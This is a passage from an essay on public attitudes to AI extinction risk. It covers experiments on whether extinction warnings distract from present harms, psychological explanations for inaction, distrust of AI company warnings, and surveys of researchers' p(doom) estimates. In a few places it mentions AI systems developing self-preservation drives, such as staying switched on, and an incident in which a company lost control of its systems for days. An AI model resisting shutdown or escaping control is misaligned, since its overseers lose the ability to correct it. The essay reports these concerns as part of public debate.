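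Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice.

One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about AI's immediate dangers, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant the impact would be.

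The table shows the effect of reading the existential headlines. A P value is the probability of getting a result at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when its P value is below 0.05. The P values here are adjusted upwards because Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses, and a few would look significant by chance.

| What people rated | Experiment and scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
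|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential risks | February, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | June, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing present-day harms | February, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | June, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present-day harms | May, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
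| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present-day harms | May, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe. They didn't consistently make people take present-day harms less seriously, and in February they had the opposite effect. Only the May result, a fall of 0.42 that narrowly missed significance, supports the critics, and it didn't recur in June. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the June effect and its unadjusted P value of 0.45 runs from roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as May's looks unlikely among the Americans in the June experiment, but a small one is still possible.

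Whichever headlines they read, participants thought AI was more capable of causing present-day harms than existential ones, and that the present-day harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two about the same, which is odd because existential risks include the end of humanity. Many participants may not have pictured what they were rating.

The experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't immediately make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs, but they don't test the effect of years of such headlines. They also don't cover institutions. Ministers have limited time, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that funding, expertise and regulators' attention could still shift even if the public's concern doesn't. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) is mostly sceptical of the distraction argument,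 but accepts that some distraction is possible when people talk only about future systems and explicitly play down current harms.

Hoes and Gilardi also did not test whether concern about prices draws attention away from AI. They compared dangers from AI with each other and did not ask participants to choose between AI and living costs such as rent.

### What people put ahead of extinction

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found in a survey that 59% of Americans agreed with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence 2023 statement and 26% disagreed. To learn why people rejected it, the organisation recruited 1,101 new respondents online for *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* and sorted the written explanations of the 342 who disagreed by theme. One explanation could count under several themes.

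| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of it | 5.0% |
| The fear is science fiction | 2.9% |

"Other priorities" came first by a wide margin, but the priorities people mentioned were mostly climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Hardly any of the published answers are about household costs. Much of this is probably because the statement put AI "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war, which led people to compare them. One person wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad". Someone who objects to the comparison may still want the government to do something about AI.

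The 36% is also a share of a minority, and amounts to about 123 people, or 11% of everyone Rethink Priorities recruited. The sample wasn't weighted to match the population. People also don't always know why they hold an opinion, so they may have thought of some of these reasons afterwards. Among those who disagreed, younger people were more likely to cite other priorities (43.3%) than older people (27.8%). Campaigners who expect young people to support them on AI may find that many already care more about another catastrophe.

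### The case for putting rent first

Someone can believe that AI is a greater danger than their everyday problems and still sensibly spend their time on those problems, because they are more likely to see results. Suppose Denise has one free evening a week and is worried about her rent. She could look for a cheaper flat or ask for an extra shift, and she would know within a month or two whether it helped. She could instead write to her representative about AI, a technology that a handful of companies control, but she would probably never find out whether the letter made a difference.

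*Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* describes a similar response, "rational prioritization", in which people under acute pressure weigh several risks and deliberately give the slower ones lower priority for a while. To an observer, this would look much like a finite pool of worry, but it involves no error of judgement. Denise may also think that AI, like bridge safety, is the government's job. She could then consistently want strict rules on AI and never mention it when a pollster asks about the country's main problem.

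The argument explains how Denise spends her evenings better than it explains her answers to pollsters. Gallup asks about the country's problems, and she has no more control over national inflation than over AI, with one vote to use on either. Trust in politicians to bring prices down doesn't seem to explain why people put prices first, either. AP reports that in the December 2025 poll, 66% of adults were only slightly or not at all confident that the government would make progress on the country's important problems. A better defence of voting on prices is that she can check the result. She sees the price of petrol every week and can vote against a politician who promised to lower it and didn't, but she has no similar way to tell whether a law has made AI safer.

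Someone who accepts the experts' warning could also reply that Denise is leaving other people out of the calculation. If a year of her evenings lowered the chance of human extinction by one in a billion, the benefit to Denise alone would be almost nothing, but across eight billion people it would be equivalent to saving eight lives, far more than most people achieve in a year of evenings. But the one-in-a-billion figure is invented. If the true figure is a thousand times smaller, the result is less than a hundredth of a life, and nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth.

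Millions of people are in Denise's position. Each can be right that her own effort would change very little, but together they leave the decision to the companies and the few voters who put AI first.

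## Why an unfamiliar and distant danger is hard to act on

Denise may be right to spend her evenings on the rent. But psychologists have also proposed reasons why people neglect a danger like AI even when they have time for it, and most of these reasons stem from the fact that nobody has lived through such a catastrophe. If one of them is the main obstacle, a better warning might overcome it. Some of them, however, rest on famous experiments whose results other laboratories have failed to reproduce.

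Trippenbach and colleagues use three of these explanations (fear of death, exponential growth and memory for what concerns oneself) to argue that talk of extinction won't mobilise people. They suggest that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable of engaging with it". Their experiment compared themes such as jobs and extinction, so even a very poor result for extinction can't show which psychological mechanism, if any, caused it.

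### How likely and how severe voters think it is

A warning about extinction could fail because people think extinction is unlikely, or because they don't take in how bad it would be. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked about likelihood and impact separately. In October 2023, 396 registered US voters and 118 AI experts used sliders to rate how likely each of 18 dangers from AI was in the next decade or two, from 0 to 100%, and its impact on society, from "negligible" to "catastrophic".

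Voters and experts both rated the existential outcomes, which here included a dystopia run by AI, as less likely but more severe than economic or ethical harms. However, voters considered the existential outcomes more likely than the experts did, which is hard to reconcile with any theory that ordinary people can't grasp the danger.

The survey may understate how severe people think extinction would be, because someone who rated a financial meltdown "catastrophic" couldn't rate extinction any higher. Extinction was also the only one of the 18 dangers that the survey presented without any hint of how it might happen. The question about the collapse of civilisation, for example, mentioned losing control of the food supply. People may have thought extinction less likely partly because they had no story of how it could happen.

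The sample of voters was small, and after weighting it was about as precise as a random sample of 140 people. Gruetzemacher and colleagues emailed 8,000 machine learning researchers, but only 120 agreed to take part, so these experts may not be typical of the field. Hoes and Gilardi found the same pattern for likelihood but not for impact, so the finding on likelihood is better supported than the one on severity.

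Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that people who disagree about how likely a danger is need to discuss its causes, while people who disagree about its impact need to discuss its effects. If that is right, a campaigner would do better to explain how extinction could happen than to dwell on how terrible it would be, since voters largely believe that already.

### Examples that come to mind

The *availability heuristic* is the habit of judging how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In 1973, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported an experiment in which people heard a list of 19 famous women and 20 less famous men. Most thought the list contained more women, because they remembered more of the women's names.

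If people judge how likely an event is by how easily they can remember examples, they should think an AI catastrophe is unlikely, because nobody can remember one. They can remember news stories about teenagers who killed themselves after confiding in a chatbot. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until such stories became prominent in August 2025, while searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low throughout. But a widely reported tragedy would make people search whether or not it changed how likely they thought such deaths were.

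The heuristic could also make people overestimate the danger. Ron Theusch, the Minnesota truck driver, brought up *The Terminator* when he talked about AI. Films also supply examples that come easily to mind, which may be one reason voters rated existential outcomes as more likely than experts did.

Psychologists have good evidence that people judge how often something happens partly by what they remember, but much weaker evidence that the feeling of ease in remembering matters in itself. In a well-known experiment, people asked to list twelve times they had been assertive rated themselves as less assertive than people asked to list six, supposedly because twelve were hard to recall. *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021), a post on the critic's blog Replication Index, argues that publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results, could explain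 all 200 significant findings of this kind. The only replication with a plan registered in advance failed. The post's conclusion that the effect has "no empirical support" goes further than one failed replication can justify, but campaigners shouldn't rely on the effect until someone replicates it successfully.

### Experience and description

Weber argued in a 2006 article on climate change that people react differently to dangers they have lived through and dangers they have only read about. She wrote that statistics arouse little emotion, and that without emotion people don't act.

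She had earlier worked with Ralph Hertwig and others on the best-known experiment in this area, published in 2004. In one of its problems, people chose between losing 3 points for certain and taking a 10% chance of losing 32. Most people who read the odds took the certain loss, while most of those who learned the odds by pressing buttons to see sample outcomes gambled. Someone who presses the risky button seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing the 32-point loss.

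Other researchers have found the same gap many times, though it was often smaller. Much of it arises because people stop sampling before they see the rare outcome.

If the risk of an AI catastrophe were 1% a year, there would be a 96% chance of getting through four years unharmed, and in that case people would have had the same experience as if the risk were zero. If the catastrophe were extinction, nobody would be left to learn from it.

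The experiment supports only part of Weber's argument. People who read the odds gave the rare loss more weight than people who learned from experience, so reading about a small chance of disaster should lead people to give it a lot of weight. That would be consistent with voters' high estimates of existential outcomes. Weber also claims that people can believe a description without feeling enough to act. This may well be true of AI, but a game played for points can't test it.

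### Psychological distance

An event can seem distant because it is far away in time or space, would happen to other people, or is unlikely. According to Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman's construal level theory, the more distant something seems, the more abstractly people think about it. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a friend's wedding. A year ahead, you think of love and well-dressed people. The day before, you wonder how to get there from your hotel. An AI catastrophe might likewise remain an abstract idea, unlike an electricity bill, which has an amount and a due date.

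In a 1998 experiment by Liberman and Trope, people imagined doing ordinary things either tomorrow or next year, then chose between two descriptions of each. For locking a door, the choices were "putting a key in the lock" and "securing the house". People who imagined next year were much more likely to choose the description that gave the purpose.

Calderon and colleagues repeated this experiment and a similar one on distance in space, and designed two more for the other kinds of distance. They had usable data from 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, and a positive number supports the theory.

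| Kind of distance | Original effect | New effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.003 to 0.16 |
| Space | 0.55 | 0.04 | −0.03 to 0.11 |
| Other people | no original | −0.27 | −0.34 to −0.19 |
| Likelihood | no original | 0.03 | −0.05 to 0.11 |

With an effect of 0.92, about 82% of the people who imagined next year would think more abstractly than the average person who imagined tomorrow. With an effect of 0.08, about 53% would, and 50% would mean no effect. The negative result for other people disappeared once Calderon and colleagues accounted for the fact that the abstract answers also differed in how positive they sounded.

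The theory's defenders reply in *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal* that many participants were inattentive or weren't native speakers, and that some translations and instructions were poor. They also report their own new experiment, in which distance in time did have an effect. Their complaints may be fair, but poor translations in one project can't explain why other replications fail too. SIPS's *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a conference abstract, reports that 19 of 20 randomly selected studies of the theory failed to replicate.

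Distance could still discourage people from acting, even if it doesn't make them think more abstractly. Many climate campaigners have assumed that distance discourages action, but van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023), in *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated*, found little evidence for this. In the polls they looked at, some with over 100,000 people from 121 countries, most people already thought climate change was happening now or soon, and close to home.

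*Most people feel 'psychologically close' to climate change, find researchers* (2023) reports that only 9 of 26 studies found that distance and climate action were related in the way campaigners expect. Of 30 experiments designed to make climate change seem closer, 25 did not show that this increased action. Some studies found that people wanted to do more when they thought about the effects on distant places.

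AI may not seem very distant in time either. Amodei's botnet scenario is set six to twelve months ahead, and Theusch can already picture driverless trucks on the interstate. If AI catastrophe seems distant to people, it is probably because they think it is unlikely, and a campaigner can't change that by saying it will happen sooner. But drawing attention to near effects might change what people base their judgment on. *“Proximising” climate change reconsidered* describes two experiments in which people who focused on distant effects of climate change relied more on their scepticism when deciding what to support, while people who focused on near effects relied more on their fear.

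### Underestimating exponential growth

People tend to expect growth to continue in nearly a straight line, even when it is exponential. Suppose AI systems can do one in every 1,000 tasks in an office, and that the number doubles every six months. After four years they could do 256 of every 1,000 tasks, but someone who assumed that every year would add three tasks, as the first year did, would expect only 13.

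| Year | Tasks in 1,000, doubling every six months | Tasks in 1,000, straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 16 | 7 |
| 3 | 64 | 10 |
| 4 | 256 | 13 |
| 5 | all 1,000 | 16 |

If AI does about 6% of the work after three years and all of it after five, people could easily conclude at year three that nothing much is happening.

In 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a pollution index for five consecutive years (3, 7, 20, 55 and 148) and asked what it would be five years later. At the same rate of growth, it would be about 22,000, but most people guessed far too low. Researchers have since found the same mistake in how people think about debt and the spread of Covid-19. In experiments from spring 2020, Joris Lammers and colleagues found that correcting Americans' idea of how fast the virus was spreading increased their support for social distancing.

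Trippenbach and colleagues argue that this bias makes scenarios of rapid AI self-improvement feel unrealistic. The argument is plausible, but they haven't tested it. It also assumes that AI progress will stay exponential, which is disputed. Someone who expects progress to level off may have reached that view through careful thought.

People can also expect AI to speed up and still not mind. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old from Albuquerque, said of AI in the October Los Angeles Times story that "once you get that ball rolling, it progresses fast on its own", but that the speed didn't really bother her. Explaining to her how doubling works would probably do little to change her mind.

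### Avoiding reminders of death

According to *terror management theory*, people cope with knowing that they will die by holding on to a view of the world that gives their lives lasting value. The theory predicts that reminders of death will make them defend that view more strongly. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that a message like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" will catch people's attention and then provoke them to dismiss it.

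In a 1994 experiment, Jeff Greenberg and colleagues asked Americans to think about their own deaths. Afterwards, these people preferred the writer of a pro-American essay to the writer of an anti-American one by a wider margin than a control group did.

*Many Labs 4* (Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, 2019) describes an attempt to repeat this in 21 American laboratories with more than 2,200 people. About half of the laboratories followed detailed advice from experts on the theory, and the others worked out their own procedure. Neither group found the effect. Overall, it was 0.07 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.17), whereas an earlier review of the published research had put the typical effect at 0.82. Other researchers analysed the data in many different ways, and most of their analyses gave evidence against the effect (Bayesian Spectacles, *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis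 of Many Labs 4*).

The timing may have affected the results. The laboratories collected their data between September 2016 and May 2017, around Donald Trump's first election, and at least one of the original authors had said they wouldn't run the study then. But *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* reports another failed replication, with 101 people in Norway and 784 in the United States.

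*Registered Replication Report* (Rife, Lambert and colleagues, 2025) tested whether writing about death makes people think about death. About 3,400 students in 11 countries wrote about either their own death or dental pain. Many of them then filled in incomplete words such as COFF_ _, which can become "coffin" or "coffee". Those who wrote about death produced 0.17 more death-related words on average, or about one extra word for every six people. The effect was stronger immediately than after a short delay, which contradicts terror management theory's claim that people suppress thoughts of death at first and that the thoughts return later.

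*Managing the terror of publication bias* (2025), a review of more than 600 studies, concludes that some of the theory's effects are probably real, though many may be spurious. It recommends that researchers planning replications assume a correlation of 0.18, which corresponds to an effect less than half as large as the earlier 0.82.

Even if the original result were solid, it would show how people judge essay writers, not that they ignore warnings. Hoes and Gilardi's participants became slightly more inclined to believe AI could cause a catastrophe after reading headlines about extinction, so they evidently didn't dismiss the message. Trippenbach and colleagues also say that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, moved the public because people remembered the Second World War and the pictures from Hiroshima. But if such memories are enough to make people engage with mass death,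 fear of death can't be the main obstacle.

### Memory for what concerns oneself

People remember information better when they relate it to themselves, which psychologists call the *self-reference effect*. In a 1977 experiment by Timothy Rogers and colleagues, people answered a question about each adjective in a series, such as whether it rhymed with another word or whether it described them. In a surprise test afterwards, they remembered the adjectives from the questions about themselves better than the others. Cynthia Symons and Blair Johnson confirmed the effect in a 1997 review of 129 studies.

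Trippenbach and colleagues point out that nobody has personal experience of an AI danger such as swarms of nanomachines taking them apart. Parents can easily imagine losing a child, so a story about a chatbot and a teenager's suicide affects them more.

The effect is well established, but it concerns memory, and most people haven't forgotten the warning. When pollsters bring it up, large majorities say they are concerned. Memory could matter more when nobody mentions the warning. Asked to name the country's most important problem, Denise may think of her last trip to the supermarket before anything she has heard on the radio. That would help explain why only 1% of people named AI in Gallup's open question, but not why so few voters choose AI from a list.

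### Having something to do about it

EP Groningen, a group of environmental psychologists, quotes a common view that psychological distance and lack of efficacy are the two biggest barriers to climate action. *Efficacy* is the belief that something can be done about a danger and that one can help do it. Someone thinking of going vegan for the climate, for example, may ask whether she could stick to the diet and whether it would reduce her carbon footprint. The evidence is considerably better for lack of efficacy as a barrier than for distance.

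In 1992, the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the *extended parallel process model* to explain why frightening messages sometimes work and sometimes don't. It has three steps:

1. People judge how bad the danger is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems minor or remote, they ignore the message.
2. If it frightens them, they judge whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out.
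3. If the answer to both is yes, they act to reduce the danger. If not, they try to reduce their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, denying the danger or getting angry with whoever warned them.

Witte tested the model with messages about AIDS and condoms. Condoms suit the model well because they are cheap, easy to use and effective, and they benefit the person who uses them.

Research on frightening messages supports the part of Witte's view about action better than the part about avoidance. Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of 127 papers in 2015 and found that such messages worked better when they also told people what they could do. The messages did some good even without that advice, and the researchers found no circumstances in which they backfired. Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues came closer to Witte's view in 2013, using only experiments that varied both the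 threat and people's ability to do something effective about it. A stronger threat changed behaviour only when that ability was high. Most of this research is about health, where people can usually do something for themselves.

In Witte's terms, Theusch fears for his job but lacks efficacy. He doesn't avoid the subject, since he discussed it with a reporter, but he seems resigned. After saying that he couldn't control AI, he added, "It's going to evolve."

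He may also be right. The public warnings since 2023 included very little for people like him to do, and a campaigner can't honestly tell him that acting would work unless some effective action exists. Low efficacy is partly due to a lack of good options, which rewording the warnings won't fix.

Distrust of politicians makes the danger even harder to act on. About four in ten Americans told AP-NORC that they trusted neither party on AI. Stephanie Stewart, the Utah science teacher who wants regulation but doesn't expect voting to help, said of politicians in Washington, "You're all just sitting there."

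### Which explanations to rely on

| Explanation | Evidence for the effect itself | Evidence that it holds back action on AI |
|---|---|---|
| No examples come to mind | Good for judging frequency, doubtful for the feeling of ease | Weak, since voters rate existential outcomes as more likely than experts do |
| Description moves people less than experience | Good for games of chance, less clear for emotion | Plausible but untested |
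| The danger seems distant | Poor | Untested for AI, and poor for climate change |
| People underestimate exponential growth | Good | Untested, though correcting the mistake changed attitudes to Covid-19 |
| People avoid reminders of death | Poor for defending a worldview, fairly good but weak for thinking about death | Almost none |
| People remember what concerns them | Good | A guess, since most people do remember the warning |
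| People see nothing they can do | Good that efficacy helps, mixed on avoidance | Plausible, but mostly from interviews |

Low efficacy is the best candidate explanation because it is consistent with both high concern and little action. Most of the other explanations imply that people would not be very worried, but polls show that they are. However, a truck driver's remark and research on condoms are not enough to prove that low efficacy explains inaction on AI.

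Researchers could test directly, without much difficulty, whether people fail to act on warnings because they feel there is little they can do. They could show two groups the same warning about extinction, give only one group something specific to do and an honest account of how much it would help, then count how many people in each group contacted their representative within a month. If the numbers were about the same, this explanation would also look like a guess.

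## Why people doubt those who give the warnings

People might find something useful to do about AI and still not trust those asking them to do it. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. Only 3% trusted them a lot. Several of that month's best-known warnings came from people at those companies.

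Distrust doesn't necessarily weaken a warning, though, because someone who thinks the people running AI companies are reckless has one more reason to fear what they build. In the same survey, 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Since 74% were distrustful, at least 47% of respondents must have been both distrustful and concerned.

Distrust probably damages the proposals that come with a warning more than the warning itself. According to Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026), 69% of Americans had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for slower development and more oversight. But 73% said the companies hadn't gone far enough to prevent serious harm, and most had limited confidence that the companies could regulate themselves.

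### The charge that the warnings are advertising

A system that could end the world would have to be extremely powerful, and investors put money into powerful technology. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that warnings of extinction can double as a pitch for the technology. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) goes further and claims that insiders who give such warnings are really saying that their own work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment. In 2021 the historian Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a technology's exaggerated claims as true.

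Critics can point to the timing of Anthropic's announcement in spring 2026 that its Mythos model was too dangerous for general release. The company made the announcement with a slick video while preparing to sell shares to the public. The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* adds that admitting a weakness makes a speaker more persuasive, especially to a sceptical audience. Other critics focus on harms the warnings leave out. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, points to data centres and AI weapons, and Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, considers the companies' environmental damage the greater threat.

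The charge that the heads of AI companies exaggerate is most convincing when it allows that they may be sincere. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to start AI companies, and investors are more likely to fund those who say so with conviction. Even if the heads of the surviving companies all believed what they said, the public would still hear a more dramatic account of AI than the evidence supports.

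A 1966 experiment suggests why the charge of self-interest matters so much. Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had people read a convicted criminal's views on the powers of the courts. He was persuasive when he argued for stronger courts, against his own interest, but unpersuasive when he argued for weaker ones. An AI executive who says his product may be deadly also seems to be arguing against his own interest, until somebody explains that fear helps him raise money.

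### How well the charge holds up

Some people who give the warnings have no AI products to sell. Hinton told the BBC in September that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, though he added, "Nobody knows how to estimate it." International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) quotes him alongside Bengio, who has called the current path Russian roulette with humanity. Academics have reputations to protect and like attention as much as anyone, but their salaries don't depend on OpenAI's valuation.

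People who resign are also harder to accuse of advertising. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, left in September and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote. He said that executives choose sensible phrases for the press and express fear in private. If he is right, they understate the danger in public, whereas critics claim they exaggerate it. But nobody outside those private conversations can check his account, and one resignation doesn't show what the remaining staff believe.

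Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, published interviews with twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies. One of them, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, told viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her. Another, Neel Nanda, said he would leave if he didn't think his work directly reduced the risks. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that Palisade found most of the interviewees through its own contacts and admits they aren't representative.

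Asking for limits on one's own company may be better evidence of sincerity, depending on the limits. Most of the limits Amodei and the July signatories want would apply to competitors too, and if every company slows down equally, the leaders keep their lead. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, told Reuters that companies exaggerate how much they need to coordinate and could stop on their own. A company that gave up revenue while its rivals carried on would be much harder to accuse of advertising.

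Some versions of the charge are wrong about what the experts asked for. The Indian Express' *The AI apocalypse is a marketing trick. And it's all about the money* (2026) claims that the unstated message of the 2023 pause letter was that the industry should regulate itself and governments should stay out. The letter asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs wouldn't stop. A better objection is that Elon Musk signed the letter in the same month he registered a new AI company, xAI.

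If the warnings are advertising, they aren't winning over the public. Reuters reports that only 11% of Americans thought AI was having a positive effect on society, while 39% thought the effect was negative. Critics could reply that the advertising is for investors, and it may be, but a warning can attract investors and still be correct. Even The Straits Times calls the evidence about Mythos unsettling, because the model had found previously unknown security flaws in several operating systems. When people profit from the warnings they give, there is good reason to look for independent evidence, most obviously from researchers who don't run AI companies.

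### What AI researchers expect

In September 2026, AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, published a large survey conducted in December 2024. Respondents' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power was 10%, and the mean was 18%. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that 51% put the chance at 10% or more and 26% at 25% or more.

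These estimates cover both extinction and a future in which people survive but permanently lose control. The change over time is also smaller than it looks. The median doubled in a year, from 5% in the previous round, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), to 10%, but the mean rose only from 16% to 18%. Since people tend to answer such questions in round numbers, a few researchers moving from 5% to 10% could be enough to double the median.

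About 10% of the researchers AI Impacts emailed replied, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply. The survey's leader argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underestimate the survey's methods because of misunderstandings. The low response rate still leaves some doubt, and the sample probably includes too few people from the leading companies, which now publish less of their research.

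The researchers disagreed about what to do about these risks. When AI Impacts asked which pace of development would make them most optimistic, 34% chose faster, 29% the current pace and 34% slower. But 72% wanted more safety research. More were seriously concerned about false information (83%) than about a powerful AI with badly chosen goals (46%).

In a separate study of over 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words. Like the voters in Gallup's poll, many AI researchers think a catastrophe is possible, but hardly any mention it first.

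Two newer surveys had similar results. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers questioned 272 experts in several rounds and showed them one another's reasoning between rounds. The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% or more for 18 of 24 kinds of risk. But the survey counted losses of over $100 billion as catastrophic, so Amodei's botnet would count even if it killed no one. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the experts' main concerns varied widely. The most common, weapons and cyberattacks, was among the top three for only 27% of them.

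The other survey is small, with 103 researchers, but the publication Cybernews ran it in October 2026, after the summer's incidents. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that nearly 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. About 30% thought it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% thought it somewhat plausible. But nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

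People who read the news mostly see individuals' opinions about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, and these opinions differ widely. AI researchers call such an estimate a p(doom), short for "probability of doom."

| Person | Estimate | What it refers to | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta | about 0% | existential catastrophe, no date | Field |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% | AI killing everyone within a decade | International Business Times |
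| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | at least 10% | extinction, no date | SMARTmania |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | over 10% | extinction within a decade | Klainerman |
| Geoffrey Irving | about 50% | extinction, no date | Klainerman |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | Klainerman |
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99% | existential catastrophe, no date | Field |

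The estimates come partly from Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) and partly from Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Some of the disagreement in the table is only apparent. For example, Williams and Hinton could agree completely if Hinton expects governments to step in. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists Hinton at about 50%, so even one person's estimate can vary a lot with the question or the year. Still, differences in wording cannot explain the gap between estimates of 0% and 99%.

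### Why the experts disagree

Field asked 111 people with training or experience in AI how far they agreed with nine statements. The answers fell into two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a tool that people can always switch off, and thought others overstate the risk of catastrophe. Others expected advanced systems to develop drives of their own, such as self-preservation. Yet 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 42% agreed that AI better than the best human scientists was too far away to worry about. At least 19% must have agreed with both statements, which is consistent if they think weaker systems could cause a catastrophe.

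The least concerned respondents also knew the least about ideas from AI safety research. One such idea is instrumental convergence, the prediction that AI systems with very different goals will pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Field infers that better explanations might change sceptics' minds. But scepticism could be the cause of the ignorance, since people don't usually read up on a subject they consider silly. The most concerned respondents knew slightly less about practical machine learning. Only about ten of the 111 respondents were safety researchers, and Field found most of them through an AI safety fellowship. His figures are also not entirely consistent. He writes in the abstract that 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but one of his tables shows that at least 37% knew a little about it.

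The best-known sceptics understand the arguments. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did. A new method may spread through laboratories in months, but hospitals and power companies adopt it slowly because mistakes can have serious consequences, which gives people time to add safeguards. In a 2024 essay, they also objected to p(doom) estimates. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire from earlier fires, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path, but nobody has comparable data or a comparable theory for extinction through AI. They concluded that governments shouldn't base policy on such numbers. The objection is strong, and it applies to LeCun's 0% as well as Yampolskiy's 99%.

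LeCun argues that language models don't understand the physical world and can't plan well, so they won't lead to superintelligence. He expects engineers to make later systems safe step by step, as they did with jet engines. His former employer, Meta, sells AI, and he now runs a start-up that is betting on a different kind of AI. Anyone who dismisses Amodei because of his financial interests should therefore be equally suspicious of LeCun. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, also doubts that language models will lead to human-level intelligence. But he signed the pause letter because he thinks unreliable systems can do great harm without being very intelligent.

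Events in 2026 have weakened some of these arguments more than others. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) mentions that AI systems have begun to solve mathematical problems that had been open for decades, so claims about what language models can't do have become riskier. The attack on Hugging Face showed that a leading company can lose control of its systems for days. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption has held up better, since neither event shows that hospitals or power companies will hand over control to AI quickly.

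### How people read disagreement

Most research on how the public interprets expert disagreement concerns climate change. In 2015, Sander van der Linden and colleagues told Americans that 97% of climate scientists agree that people are causing global warming. Participants gave higher estimates of how many scientists agree, and those whose estimates rose also tended to become more worried and more supportive of action. A later study of over 10,000 people in 27 countries confirmed that such messages correct people's idea of the consensus and slightly increase belief in climate change and worry about it, but found no effect on support for public action.

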